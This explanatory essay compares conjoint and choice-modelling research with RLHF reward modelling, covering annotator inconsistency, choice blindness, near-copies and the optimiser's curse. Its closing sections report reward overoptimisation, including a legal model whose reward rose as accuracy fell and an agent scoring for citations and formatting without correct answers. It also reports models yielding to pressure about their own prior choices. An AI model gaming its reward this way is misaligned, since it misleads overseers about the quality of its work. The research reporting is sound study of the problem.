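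Developers often turn rankings into pairs, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting answers from larger sets in this way might be more robust, but that depends on what annotators record. With the four Oppenheimer responses, if annotators pick only the best one, each choice of GPT-3.5 yields three wins over GPT-4, while each choice of GPT-4 yields one win over GPT-3.5 and two over other GPT-4 responses. For every 100 annotators, GPT-3.5 then wins 3 × 30 = 90 of the 160 contests between the two systems, again 56%. If annotators rank all four, each ranking yields three contests between the systems, and GPT-4 correctly wins 70% of them. The exploded logit, applied to the same rankings, also puts GPT-4 first but overstates its lead, predicting that it wins 80% of direct contests.

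The riskiest data therefore come from people who pick one response out of many. In customer service, for example, an agent chooses among several suggested replies and the developer uses the choice as feedback.

### Learning which responses people like together

Unlike pairs, larger choice sets can also reveal which responses people tend to like together, if the model doesn't assume IIA. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for any correlated probit model with three or more options, infinitely many others predict exactly the same results for every pair. Best-of-three choices do determine all the averages and correlations, except for a shift and a change of scale that don't affect any choice.

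The number of answers their estimation method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and they prove that no method can do much better. Ten times as many options require about a hundred times as many answers. That is feasible for a sushi menu, but a chatbot keeps writing new responses, so a developer would have to predict correlations from features of the text.

In their experiments, the model saw how a person ranked four items and predicted which of two others the person would prefer. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

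| Data | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal averages, strong correlations | 50 | 50 | 79 |
| Sushi (the set that everyone ranked in full) | 66 | 65 | 68 |
| Jokes | 61 | 59 | 61 |

On film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens, the best-of-three model was within about a point of plain logit. The researchers attribute this modest improvement to strong differences in the films' average popularity. Correlations mattered more when the models were used to choose a menu. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the logit model selected fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, the two most popular on average. The best-of-three model replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides people and appeals more to those who care less for tuna. This menu included the favourite of more people in the test group. Choosing two drafts for a chatbot to offer its user is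 a similar problem, but none of these experiments used chatbot responses.

### Near-copies in pairwise data

Near-copies can also distort a reward model trained on pairs, because its ranking follows the Borda count, or average winning share, which changes with the mix of responses. Suppose annotators disagree about three responses, and the developer adds a copy of C:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average with one C | Average with two copies of C |
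|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| B | 40% | | 65% | 52.5% | 57% |

When every pair is compared equally often, the reward model ranks A above B before the copy is added and B above A afterwards. If a single logit model described everyone, A would beat C 74% of the time instead of 50%, and adding the copy would change nothing.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard reward learning has this weakness. Their remedy gives a response less weight if the dataset contains others like it. If each copy of C counts half, A ranks first again. In a test with one prompt and language models as annotators, adding near-copies changed the standard reward model much more than the weighted one. But the method needs a good measure of similarity. If it treated a correct answer and a subtly wrong one as copies because they share most of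 their words, it would give both too little weight.

In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), standard training on two options almost always produced the one that most people preferred, but when a third option was added to the data, it almost always produced the other of the original two. The paper proposes a maximal lottery instead, which is the response, or random mix of responses, that wins at least half the time against every alternative. This method kept the majority's favourite in both cases.

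Developers often sample both responses in a pair from the same model, so near-copies are common. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where each chatbot has one Bradley-Terry score, to test how people judge related chatbots. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive contests, but their results against other chatbots implied only 60.3%. Between versions of one chatbot, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied, which turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. The ratio was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company.

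These results fit a correlated probit or nested logit model. Two related answers share most of the qualities that people disagree about, so the few remaining differences decide the vote. Uneven attention, which Xing proposed as a reason why single scores fail, would have the opposite effect and make similar answers harder to tell apart. But voters also declared more ties between related chatbots, and counting those ties reduces the figure for versions from 1.37 to about 1.2. Correcting for similarity hardly changed the leaderboard.

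Bakshi and colleagues also looked for the red-bus effect by giving four language models menus of three answers. If the answers were equally good and near-copies took votes only from each other, replacing an unrelated answer with a near-copy of the second would raise the log-odds of choosing the third over the second by about 0.69. The rise was 0.10, and when the researchers compared choices within each prompt it was only 0.03, which isn't distinguishable from zero. Related chatbots tend to do well on the same prompts, which probably explains part of the larger figure. The smaller figure is more relevant to a reward model, which scores responses to a given prompt. However, two samples from one model may resemble each other more than these answers did. In an older dataset of human judgments of summaries, the log-odds for pairs from the same model were 1.17 times as large as expected, but the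 effect wasn't clear in the training portion alone.

IIA alone therefore gives a developer who collects ordinary pairs little reason to replace the logit formula. Removing or down-weighting near-copies is an easier precaution, particularly on prompts where annotators disagree. If annotators instead pick the best of four or more samples from one model, the developer should ask for full rankings or fit a choice model in which similar responses can split votes.

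## Do people hold the stable, additive values the model assumes?

Choice-based conjoint assumes that each person has a value for every attribute level, adds those values up, and applies the same values to every question. Some people don't fit this description. One user may reject any answer with a factual error, however good the rest is. Another may never have thought about how long an answer should be before taking a survey about it.

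### People who let one attribute decide

Suppose a laptop buyer looks at price first and keeps only the cheapest models. If two are left, the buyer compares brands, and looks at memory only if the brands tie too. Psychologists call this lexicographic choice, because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. In Sawtooth Software's 2010 conference proceedings, Keith Chrzan, John Zepp and Joseph White cite research suggesting that up to two thirds of respondents may choose like this.

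An additive model can reproduce such choices. If accuracy is worth 4 points, brevity 2 and a friendly tone 1, an accurate answer beats any inaccurate one, because brevity and tone together are worth only 3. Brevity then decides between two equally accurate answers. But the smaller values are hard to estimate. The most efficient designs avoid showing the same level of an attribute twice in one question, so every laptop in a question has a different price. If someone always picks the cheapest, their choices reveal nothing about how they value brand or memory.

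Chrzan and colleagues simulated respondents who valued the three levels of one attribute at −100, 0 and 100, and the levels of three other attributes between −3 and 2. When no survey question repeated a level, hierarchical Bayes estimated the main attribute's levels at −31, −63 and 94. The two lower levels were in the wrong order because the simulated people always picked the highest. The estimates for the other attributes had the wrong signs, the wrong order or both. But the estimates were often good when the simulated people differed in which attribute dominated.

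The researchers then surveyed 1,200 recent laptop buyers, whom they expected to decide mainly by operating system and price. Each buyer took one of four versions of the survey, and everyone answered the same holdout questions. The table shows, for three of the versions, the average error in predicting the choices of people who took the other versions, in percentage points:

| Laptops in the holdout question | Survey with no repeated levels | Survey that repeats operating systems | Survey showing three attributes at a time |
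|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 3.0 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| Same operating system | 12.8 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Same operating system and price | 12.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

All the models were additive, and with a suitable survey they predicted these buyers' choices fairly well. The standard design did best on questions like its own and worst when the laptops tied on what mattered most. Such ties are common in shops, so a holdout test without them can make a survey look better than it is. A smaller study of 396 students choosing boxed lunches had a similar result. When all the lunches contained the same sandwich, the standard design predicted 62% of choices and a design that repeated sandwiches predicted 68%.

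People may also only appear to choose lexicographically. The prices in a survey may be so far apart that price decides every question, or respondents may look at only one row of the table to finish sooner. Their answers would look the same as those of someone who cares about only one attribute.

Large reward models don't have to score a response by adding up its attributes. They can learn, for example, that brevity matters only in accurate answers. But they also depend on informative pairs. If every pair has one correct and one wrong response, and annotators always pick the correct one, the data don't show which of two correct responses people would prefer.

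### Cut-offs and ignored attributes

A cut-off is a level that rules an option out, such as a price above someone's budget. Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, added cut-offs to the logit model. Let $I_i$ be 1 if option $i$ passes a person's screening and 0 if it fails. The choice probability becomes

$$P(i) = \frac{I_i\, e^{V_i}}{\sum_j I_j\, e^{V_j}}$$

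Under a conjunctive rule, an option passes only if it is acceptable on every attribute the person screens on. Under a disjunctive rule, it passes if at least one attribute is good enough. Under a compensatory rule, its total utility has to reach a minimum.

A large negative part-worth has almost the same effect as a cut-off in most questions. If an error lowers an answer's utility by 5 units, the answer has less than a 1% chance of being chosen over an otherwise equal one. The two models' predictions differ when the answer with the error is exceptional in other ways. If it is 5 units better on everything else, it would win half the time under the additive model and never under a cut-off.

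In a conjoint study of cameras, Gilbride and Allenby estimated that 92% of respondents ruled out cameras based on at least one attribute. They inferred this from respondents' choices, so some of them may have had strong preferences without a strict cut-off.

Asking people for their cut-offs hasn't worked well. As an earlier example showed, people often choose things they said they would never buy. In Sawtooth Software's 2000 proceedings, Curtis Frazier and Michael Patterson used a study of 450 people to compare a model that penalised options violating a person's stated cut-offs with a hierarchical Bayes model that had no such penalties. Hierarchical Bayes predicted both individual choices and market shares better. But it also estimated separate part-worths for each person, so the comparison doesn't show that cut-offs are unimportant.

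Respondents can also ignore an attribute entirely, which researchers call attribute non-attendance. A part-worth of zero for price is correct if a traveller ignores price because it doesn't matter to them, but it poorly predicts which tickets they will buy if they skipped the price row only because the table was long. Skipping the price row also distorts every value expressed in money. In the first train example, an hour was worth 1.2 units and a euro 0.1, so an hour was worth 12 euros. If half of a group with these values skipped the price row, the average effect of a euro would fall to 0.05 and an hour would seem to be worth 24 euros.

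Jenke, Bansak and colleagues (2021), in *Using Eye-Tracking to Understand Decision-Making in Conjoint Experiments*, recorded where people looked in tables with different numbers of attributes and profiles. People looked at a smaller share of the larger tables, but their choices changed little. They also tended to look most at the attributes that most affected their choices. This is reassuring for the additive model, since people seem mainly to skip attributes they care less about.

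### More levels, more importance

The additive model also assumes that the questionnaire doesn't affect the values. The best-known evidence against this is the number-of-levels effect, where adding levels between the same extremes makes an attribute look more important. Marco Hoogerbrugge found this effect in commercial studies.

With rankings, arithmetic alone can cause the effect. Suppose a traveller always prefers the cheaper train, and prefers a direct train if the prices are equal. Fares of 20 and 40 euros give four journeys, scored from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. The cheap journeys average 3.5 and the expensive ones 1.5, a difference of 2. Direct journeys average 1 more than those with a change, so price has 67% of the importance. Adding fares of 27 and 33 euros gives eight journeys, scored from 8 to 1. Those at 20 euros now average 7.5 and those at 40 euros still average 1.5,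 a difference of 6. The difference between direct journeys and those with a change is still 1, so price now has 86% of the importance, although the traveller's preferences are the same.

Ratings don't have this built-in problem, because a respondent can give the 20-euro and 40-euro trains the same scores however many fares lie between them. But Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Reibstein (1990), in *The Effect of Differences in the Number of Attribute Levels*, found the effect was just as strong with ratings. In a later ratings study of refrigerators, Wittink and others described energy cost with four levels instead of two, over the same range, and its importance more than doubled. People may pay more attention to an attribute that keeps changing, and they may also spread out their ratings as if ranking the options.

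The effect seems to be weaker in choice surveys. Orme and Hewett (2023), in *Number of Levels Effect in CBC*, randomly assigned people to surveys with between 2 and 21 levels of one attribute. One study was about the price of televisions and the other about the driving range of electric cars. The table gives that attribute's share of total importance:

| Number of levels | Television price | Driving range |
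|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 49% |
| 3 | 25% | 51% |
| 4 | 35% | 50% |
| 11 | 43% | 57% |
| 21 | 38% | 56% |

Importance rose by 7 to 10 points between 2 and 21 levels, far less than in the refrigerator study, and didn't rise between 11 and 21. The television figures are imprecise. They come from the 575 people who remained after the researchers removed the 59% of the sample whose answers to an earlier exercise looked random. The only statistically significant difference in the television figures was between 3 and 11 levels. The car study had 801 people, and only 21% of its sample failed the same check.

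An attribute's importance also depends on its range, as the first train example showed, and often it should. The range distorts people's values only if it changes how much they care about the same 10-euro difference.

The order of the attributes may matter too. In an experiment with about 300 people, Hoogerbrugge found that the attribute at the top of the screen gained importance when each question contained more options. He suspected that people with more to read concentrate on what they see first.

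### Choosing and matching

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) showed that the type of question can change the weights people give to attributes, even when the options are identical. One problem compared two road safety programmes. The first would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, and the second would leave 570 and cost $12 million. About two thirds of respondents chose the first, which spends an extra $43 million to prevent 70 casualties, or about $614,000 each.

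In a task called matching, other respondents saw the same programmes with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who writes 40 million for the first programme must think that it isn't worth 55 million, and should therefore choose the second. Answers from 96% of these respondents implied a preference for the second programme.

Tversky and colleagues propose that choosing invites people to look for a reason, and being better on the most important attribute is an easy reason to give. Matching forces them to work out an exchange rate between lives and money. The resulting difference between choice and matching is called the prominence effect, and Vriens and colleagues used it to explain why ratings and choices gave different attribute importances. A follow-up, *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found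 that judgments of how strongly people prefer one option behave like choices, while ratings fall between choice and matching.

If annotators behave the same way, a reward model trained on comparisons will give the most important quality more weight than one trained on ratings. Asking annotators whether a response is slightly or much better won't remove the difference. A researcher who wants to predict choices in a shop has good reason to prefer weights from choices. A developer who wants to know how much accuracy users would give up for a shorter answer might do better with matching, because it measures that trade-off directly.

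### Do values drift during a long survey?

People learn what they want as they answer, and they also get tired. In an eye-tracking study by Martin Meißner, Sören Scholz and Reinhold Decker, published in Sawtooth Software's 2010 proceedings, respondents looked relatively more at brand in the first questions and at price in the later ones. They also looked at slightly fewer attributes as the survey went on.

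If everyone sees the questions in the same order, this drift can affect the estimates. Suppose the questions about expensive brands all come at the end, when people have become more sensitive to price. The expensive brands will then look less popular than they are. *Dynamic Models Incorporating Individual Heterogeneity* proposes a version of hierarchical Bayes that lets part-worths change from question to question, with a common trend and individual differences around it. Its simulations show that researchers should balance the order of the questions across people when values change.

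In political surveys the drift seems to matter little. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2018), in *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*, asked members of two online panels to complete as many as 30 choice tasks. Answer quality declined slightly but detectably. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) increased the number of attributes instead. The estimates for the main attributes were generally stable, and careless answering rose modestly.

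These experiments are good evidence that a researcher can ask 20 questions instead of 10. They are less informative about annotators, who may judge hundreds of pairs. They also couldn't detect a distortion that is the same in every question, as it would be if choosing made people put too much weight on the main attribute.

### Are preferences made up on the spot?

Some psychologists draw a stronger conclusion from results like the prominence effect. They think people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind, so there is no existing value for the survey to distort. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that many people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people respond differently to a treatment when its 90% survival rate is described as 10%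 mortality. The political scientist Philip Converse had found in 1964 that when people were asked the same policy question again much later, many gave answers almost unrelated to their first ones.

Critics reply that people can have real preferences and still need help to find them. The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people discover what they want through practice and feedback, so strange answers should become rarer with experience. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that people have lasting tastes even for some products they haven't tried yet, and that experiments on unfamiliar choices can miss these tastes.

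The evidence that people hold stable values, rather than inventing them when asked, depends on the subject. When asked again a week after a conjoint survey, 80% of people made the same choice between two political candidates. The Swiss survey reproduced the discrimination by origin that voters had shown in real votes more than ten years earlier. Both results would be unlikely if people were inventing everything on the spot. But someone who has strong views about immigration may have none about which of two greetings a chatbot should use.

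In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to annotators. They suggest that a genuine preference should be stable over time, survive a change of wording, predict behaviour, and fit with the person's related attitudes. They accept that many choices between a clearly good and a clearly bad response meet these conditions, but are more worried about judgments of political neutrality, emotional support or harm.

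Inconsistent answers can still be informative. If an annotator prefers response A to B in 75% of situations, the random utility model treats this as a weak preference for A. That is often reasonable, but not if the annotator prefers B whenever B sounds more confident. Averaging over many annotators removes random variation, but not a bias they all share.

Even perfectly consistent annotators can mislead the developer. When asked which response is more helpful, one may always pick the more informative response and another the more comforting one. Each has a stable preference, but they interpret "helpful" differently, and repeating the question wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewriting the instructions in such cases instead of training a separate model for each annotator.

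To show that the problem matters, they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data. This changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Carelessness could cause such a shift. Suppose two thirds of annotators are careful and rate a prompt 20 for harm, while the rest click at random and average 50. Removing the careless annotators lowers the mean from 30 to 20. But inconsistent annotators may instead be people who find the question hard because they see both sides. Clayton and colleagues found that consistency differed by age, sex and race, so filtering can change whose views the data represent.

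### Annotators who didn't notice a swapped answer

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly switch what a person has chosen and see whether the person notices. In the original version, people picked the more attractive of two faces, received the photograph of the other, and explained their choice. They failed to notice about 87% of the switches.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with chatbot responses. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of responses, as annotators do. After four of each person's choices, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected response as the one they had selected. Participants detected 9% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 detected none.

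One participant chose a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page asking for reasons showed the other response instead, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object after the sun and moon, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Some others gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they seem to have remembered something without objecting to the switch. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches, including nine who described them afterwards but had reported none at the time.

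The experiment shows that written explanations are weak evidence of why annotators chose a response. It doesn't show that 91% of their choices were arbitrary, because the switch came after the choice and participants couldn't see the two responses side by side again. Someone can have a good reason for preferring one of two unfamiliar texts and forget a minute later which one they chose. Asking people to choose again is a better test of whether they have a preference, and in the political surveys about three quarters made the same choice. A more worrying result for developers is that Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%.

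Wu also tested whether language models would make more reliable judges. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of responses, and Wu then calmly told them that they had chosen the other response. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. But the models could still see the reasons they had written. When their first answer contained only a letter, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Open pressure to change a choice worked much more often, with a median rate of 91% among the thirteen models with a clean test. Newer models may resist better, but a model that can look up its last answer doesn't necessarily have a stable preference.

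Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the labels reversed at random. Reversing 16% of labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses for a small model, while a larger model's gap halved at 33%. Accuracy hardly changed at first. With 10% of labels reversed, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so a developer who checks only accuracy might not notice. Part of the narrowing in the gap is expected, because a logit model should learn a smaller gap from less consistent answers, as the earlier calculation with swapped labels showed. However, the small model also reversed its ranking of the two responses in 11% of pairs.

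Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing those on the clearest 30%. Wu connects this with choice blindness, because the language models were easier to mislead about close pairs. But the test reversed every label in the chosen group. Annotators with no preference would pick the other response only about half the time, so the damage from real annotators should be smaller.

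Reversing half of all the labels removed all information about which response people preferred. Yet the correlation between the reward model's scores and response length rose to 0.39, from 0.16 with the original labels. A reward model can therefore appear to have learned a preference that isn't in the data.

### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

When people's answers don't fit a preference model, researchers usually change the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), tried to change the answers instead. Participants learned the rules of a driving game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared short stretches of driving.

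Most RLHF methods for such tasks assume that people prefer the stretch in which the vehicle collects more points. An alternative is that people judge the quality of the decisions, which the researchers measure by regret. When moves have predictable results, regret is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left( \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \right)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the most points the vehicle can still earn from position $s$, $s_0$ and $s_{\text{end}}$ are the first and last positions, and $r_t$ are the points from each move. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination, so the best possible result is 50 − 6 = 44. One driver moves three steps closer, which loses 3 points and leaves 47 to earn, so the regret is zero. Another drives three steps the wrong way but picks up two coins, losing 1 point overall. That leaves 41 to earn, so the regret is 4, which reflects worse decisions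 even though this driver has more points so far than the first.

The researchers tried to move people towards each way of judging:

| Change to the survey | People per group | Towards points collected | Towards quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the points or the regret for each path | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
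| Train them in one game, test them in another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small shift | Not statistically significant |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To focus people on points, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To focus them on decisions, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. The training in regret did not carry over to a new game, probably because it was tiring. People in that group reported more trouble concentrating. Also, people's answers were already fairly close to the regret model without training.

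Changing the question can have unexpected effects. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping to focus them on where the vehicle ended up. Instead, people shifted significantly towards judging the quality of decisions.

Answers that fit the assumed model better usually, but not always, produced a better reward function. People trained to count points did so reliably, but the reward functions learned from their answers led to worse driving than those learned from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the points model, which can leave the correct reward function undetermined even if everyone follows it. The difference between the two ways of judging mostly disappears for single chatbot responses, but it matters more for AI agents that carry out long tasks, where a poor decision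 can have a lucky result.

### Better measurement or a different value?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods leave people's underlying values unchanged. That is reasonable in their experiment, because the values were the game's points, which everyone had learned beforehand. The researchers could also check whether the learned reward function led to high scores. Annotators aren't given point values for honesty or warmth, so a developer who changes the question they answer can't check the result this way.

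Suppose a developer trains annotators to give each response 5 points for accuracy and 2 for brevity, then pick the one with the higher total. An additive model will fit their choices almost perfectly and estimate that accuracy is worth 2.5 times as much as brevity. The developer chose that ratio, so it isn't evidence of what annotators or users value, and the close fit would hide this. Training annotators this way is still a legitimate way to apply a policy consistently, as a company might want for medical advice.

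A clearer question can also help people report what they already care about. Researchers can check this by testing whether the answers predict something the training couldn't have influenced directly, such as which response users are still glad they followed a week later. If the new question improves those predictions, it has probably improved the measurement. People may just have learned the formula if their choices fit it better but the predictions don't improve.

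Annotators may also change their answers without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were teaching an AI system sometimes set aside their own judgment to teach it the norms they thought it should follow. A person who would enjoy a flattering answer might rate it lower because they think a chatbot shouldn't flatter people. Whether that makes the data better or worse depends on whether the developer wants to know what people enjoy or what they think a chatbot should do.

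Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket. Winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision, and a single question about preference can't capture both judgments. Developers could ask about each one and keep the answers separate. For a chatbot, one group of annotators could say which answer they enjoyed more, and another could say which they would want a friend to rely on. Where the groups disagree, the developer has to decide which judgment the reward model should learn.

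## What happens when the estimated values are used as a target?

Most conjoint studies forecast how people will choose among products an analyst has described. A chatbot trained on a reward model, by contrast, will write more of whatever that model overrates. In conjoint research, the closest parallel is when a company searches for the product with the highest predicted share or revenue.

### Why the best estimate is usually too high

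Suppose a rail company surveys travellers about three new timetables, each of which would actually attract 30% of them. The estimates are right on average but have a standard error of 4 percentage points. The highest of the three estimates will average 33.4%, so if the company picks that timetable, it should expect the share of travellers to fall 3.4 points short of the estimate. If the company compares 1,000 equally good timetables, the highest estimate will average 43%.

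Each of the 1,000 estimates is unbiased, but the highest one usually ranks first because its error happened to be positive. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to get less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected simulation, this shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because fewer of the choices then depend on chance errors.

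The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces the term to that paper and notes that its remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, the same kind of shrinkage that conjoint researchers apply to part-worths. Suppose the true shares vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 3 points. An estimate with a standard error of 4 points then gets a weight of 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36, so an estimate of 43% shrinks to 34.7%. If all the estimates are equally precise, shrinkage corrects the forecast without changing which timetable wins. If their precision differs, the winner can change. An estimate of 42% with a standard error of 4 shrinks to 34.3%, while one of 38% with a standard error of 2 shrinks to 35.5%, so the company should pick the second timetable.

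### Levels that nobody tested

Shrinkage reduces the effect of noise, but it doesn't fix a model that is wrong where nobody collected data. Suppose a survey tests chatbot answers of 50, 100 and 150 words and estimates part-worths of −1, 0 and +1. It didn't test 1,000 words, but a straight line fitted to these estimates gives that length a part-worth of +18, which would outweigh any factual error if accuracy is worth 2. In reality, people might stop caring about extra length at 200 words and start to dislike it at 400.

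A holdout test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the line is accurate for every length in the survey. But because of the mistake, a search for the best answer would choose the longest one allowed. Analysts can avoid this by simulating only products whose levels lie within the tested range.

### Product lines that survive a wrong model

In *Robust Product Line Design*, Bertsimas and Mišić (2016) calculated how much a company could lose by trusting one estimated model. They used a survey in which 330 people each compared 16 pairs of laptop bags. The bags had ten attributes, which allowed 3,584 different products. The company had to choose five of these to sell against three rival bags, which gave it nearly 5 quadrillion possible product lines.

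They first looked for the line with the highest predicted revenue under a latent class model with eight segments. The prediction was $67.02 per customer. They then fitted the same kind of model to 100 random resamples of the respondents. Under the least favourable of these models, the line earned $51.60, 23% less than predicted. A robust line, chosen to do as well as possible under its own least favourable model, earned at least $58.15.

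Changing the type of model did more damage. The table gives predicted revenue per customer for product lines designed under three models an analyst might reasonably have used. In the first-choice model, each customer buys the bag with the highest estimated utility for them.

| Line designed for | If the first-choice model is right | If three segments is right | If twelve segments is right |
|---|---|---|---|
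| First-choice model | $72.82 | $55.74 | $56.39 |
| Three segments | $40.98 | $65.34 | $61.32 |
| Twelve segments | $48.49 | $62.93 | $65.80 |
| All three (robust) | $63.69 | $63.43 | $63.38 |

The line designed for three segments would lose 37% if the first-choice model were right. The robust line earns about the same in every case, but it gives up $9 per customer if that model is right. Wang and Gutierrez (2022) warn about such missed opportunities in *Robust Product Line Design by Protecting the Downside While Minding the Upside*. They discuss minimising the largest regret instead, which is the rule Chidambaram and colleagues proposed for groups of chatbot users.

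The figures describe worst cases for bags that nobody sold. Bertsimas and Mišić also cite a test by Belloni and colleagues (2008), in which random errors in the part-worths left revenue only 2% to 5% below the forecast. There is some evidence that robust designs also do better with new people. In a large commercial dataset, *A robust approach to the share-of-choice product design problem* (2012) found that these designs satisfied significantly more people outside the sample than designs from earlier methods.

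### Reward overoptimisation

A company with a bad forecast still sells an ordinary laptop bag, but a chatbot can get worse the longer a developer trains it on a flawed reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized responses to score higher on the smaller models. They did this either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$, which means generating $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score. As the smaller models' scores rose, the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

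They measured how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new chatbot's responses, of the log of how much more likely each response has become. If $d$ is its square root, the gold score under best-of-$n$ followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the true gain peaks at 1.25 when the developer picks the best of about 1,400 responses. Picking from 22,000 lowers it to 1.20. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

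The optimiser's curse alone doesn't explain the fall. If each score were the true value plus an independent error, with both normally distributed and equally variable, the true value would keep rising, on average half as fast as the score. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation produces answers outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model would learn to prefer length without limit. They had seen trained models write very long answers when people wanted short ones, but they didn't test this explanation directly, and occasional enormous errors could also produce a fall.

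Not every flawed reward model produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a model that overrates all responses by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. The damage comes from errors that favour particular kinds of response. Removing the reward model doesn't prevent this damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train the chatbot directly on preferences, and correcting for length didn't solve the problem.

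### Recent measurements

The problem has persisted in newer systems. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a model during training on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a test of 320 questions, 141 of the model's answers went from right to wrong after training, and only 4 went from wrong to right. Its answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

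*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training an AI agent, reports that exact matches with the correct answer fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward looked healthy. Because the score was additive, the agent could earn points for searching, for citations that looked well grounded and for correct formatting without finding the right answer. A rule that gives no points for style unless the answer is correct would work like the cut-offs in conjoint models and remove the incentive to do this.

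Even a rising success rate can be misleading. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots whose overall success improved during training while one kind of failure became more common.

How far a developer can safely go depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the average true gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

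Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the responses' true values, $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting model that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation. $K$ should therefore grow only with the logarithm of $M$.

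They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, and used a large reward model to label them. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, though one based on $\log M$ did almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues compare the task to choosing the best of many independent values from noisy comparisons, the setting in which the optimiser's curse arises. But all the responses in their tests came from the starting model, so the tests don't cover a chatbot that learns to write things the starting model almost never would.

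### Tested ranges and worst cases

In RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the starting model partly serves the purpose of a tested range, because it discourages responses that the starting model would hardly ever write. But it limits the total change in probabilities rather than the amount of any one attribute. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's responses flatters the user shamelessly. A chatbot that always writes this kind of response has a KL divergence of about 6.9. A chatbot that always uses the same one of two equally common synonyms in ten places has about the same divergence, so it gets about the same penalty for a harmless change. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, although they caution that this may depend on the training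 settings.

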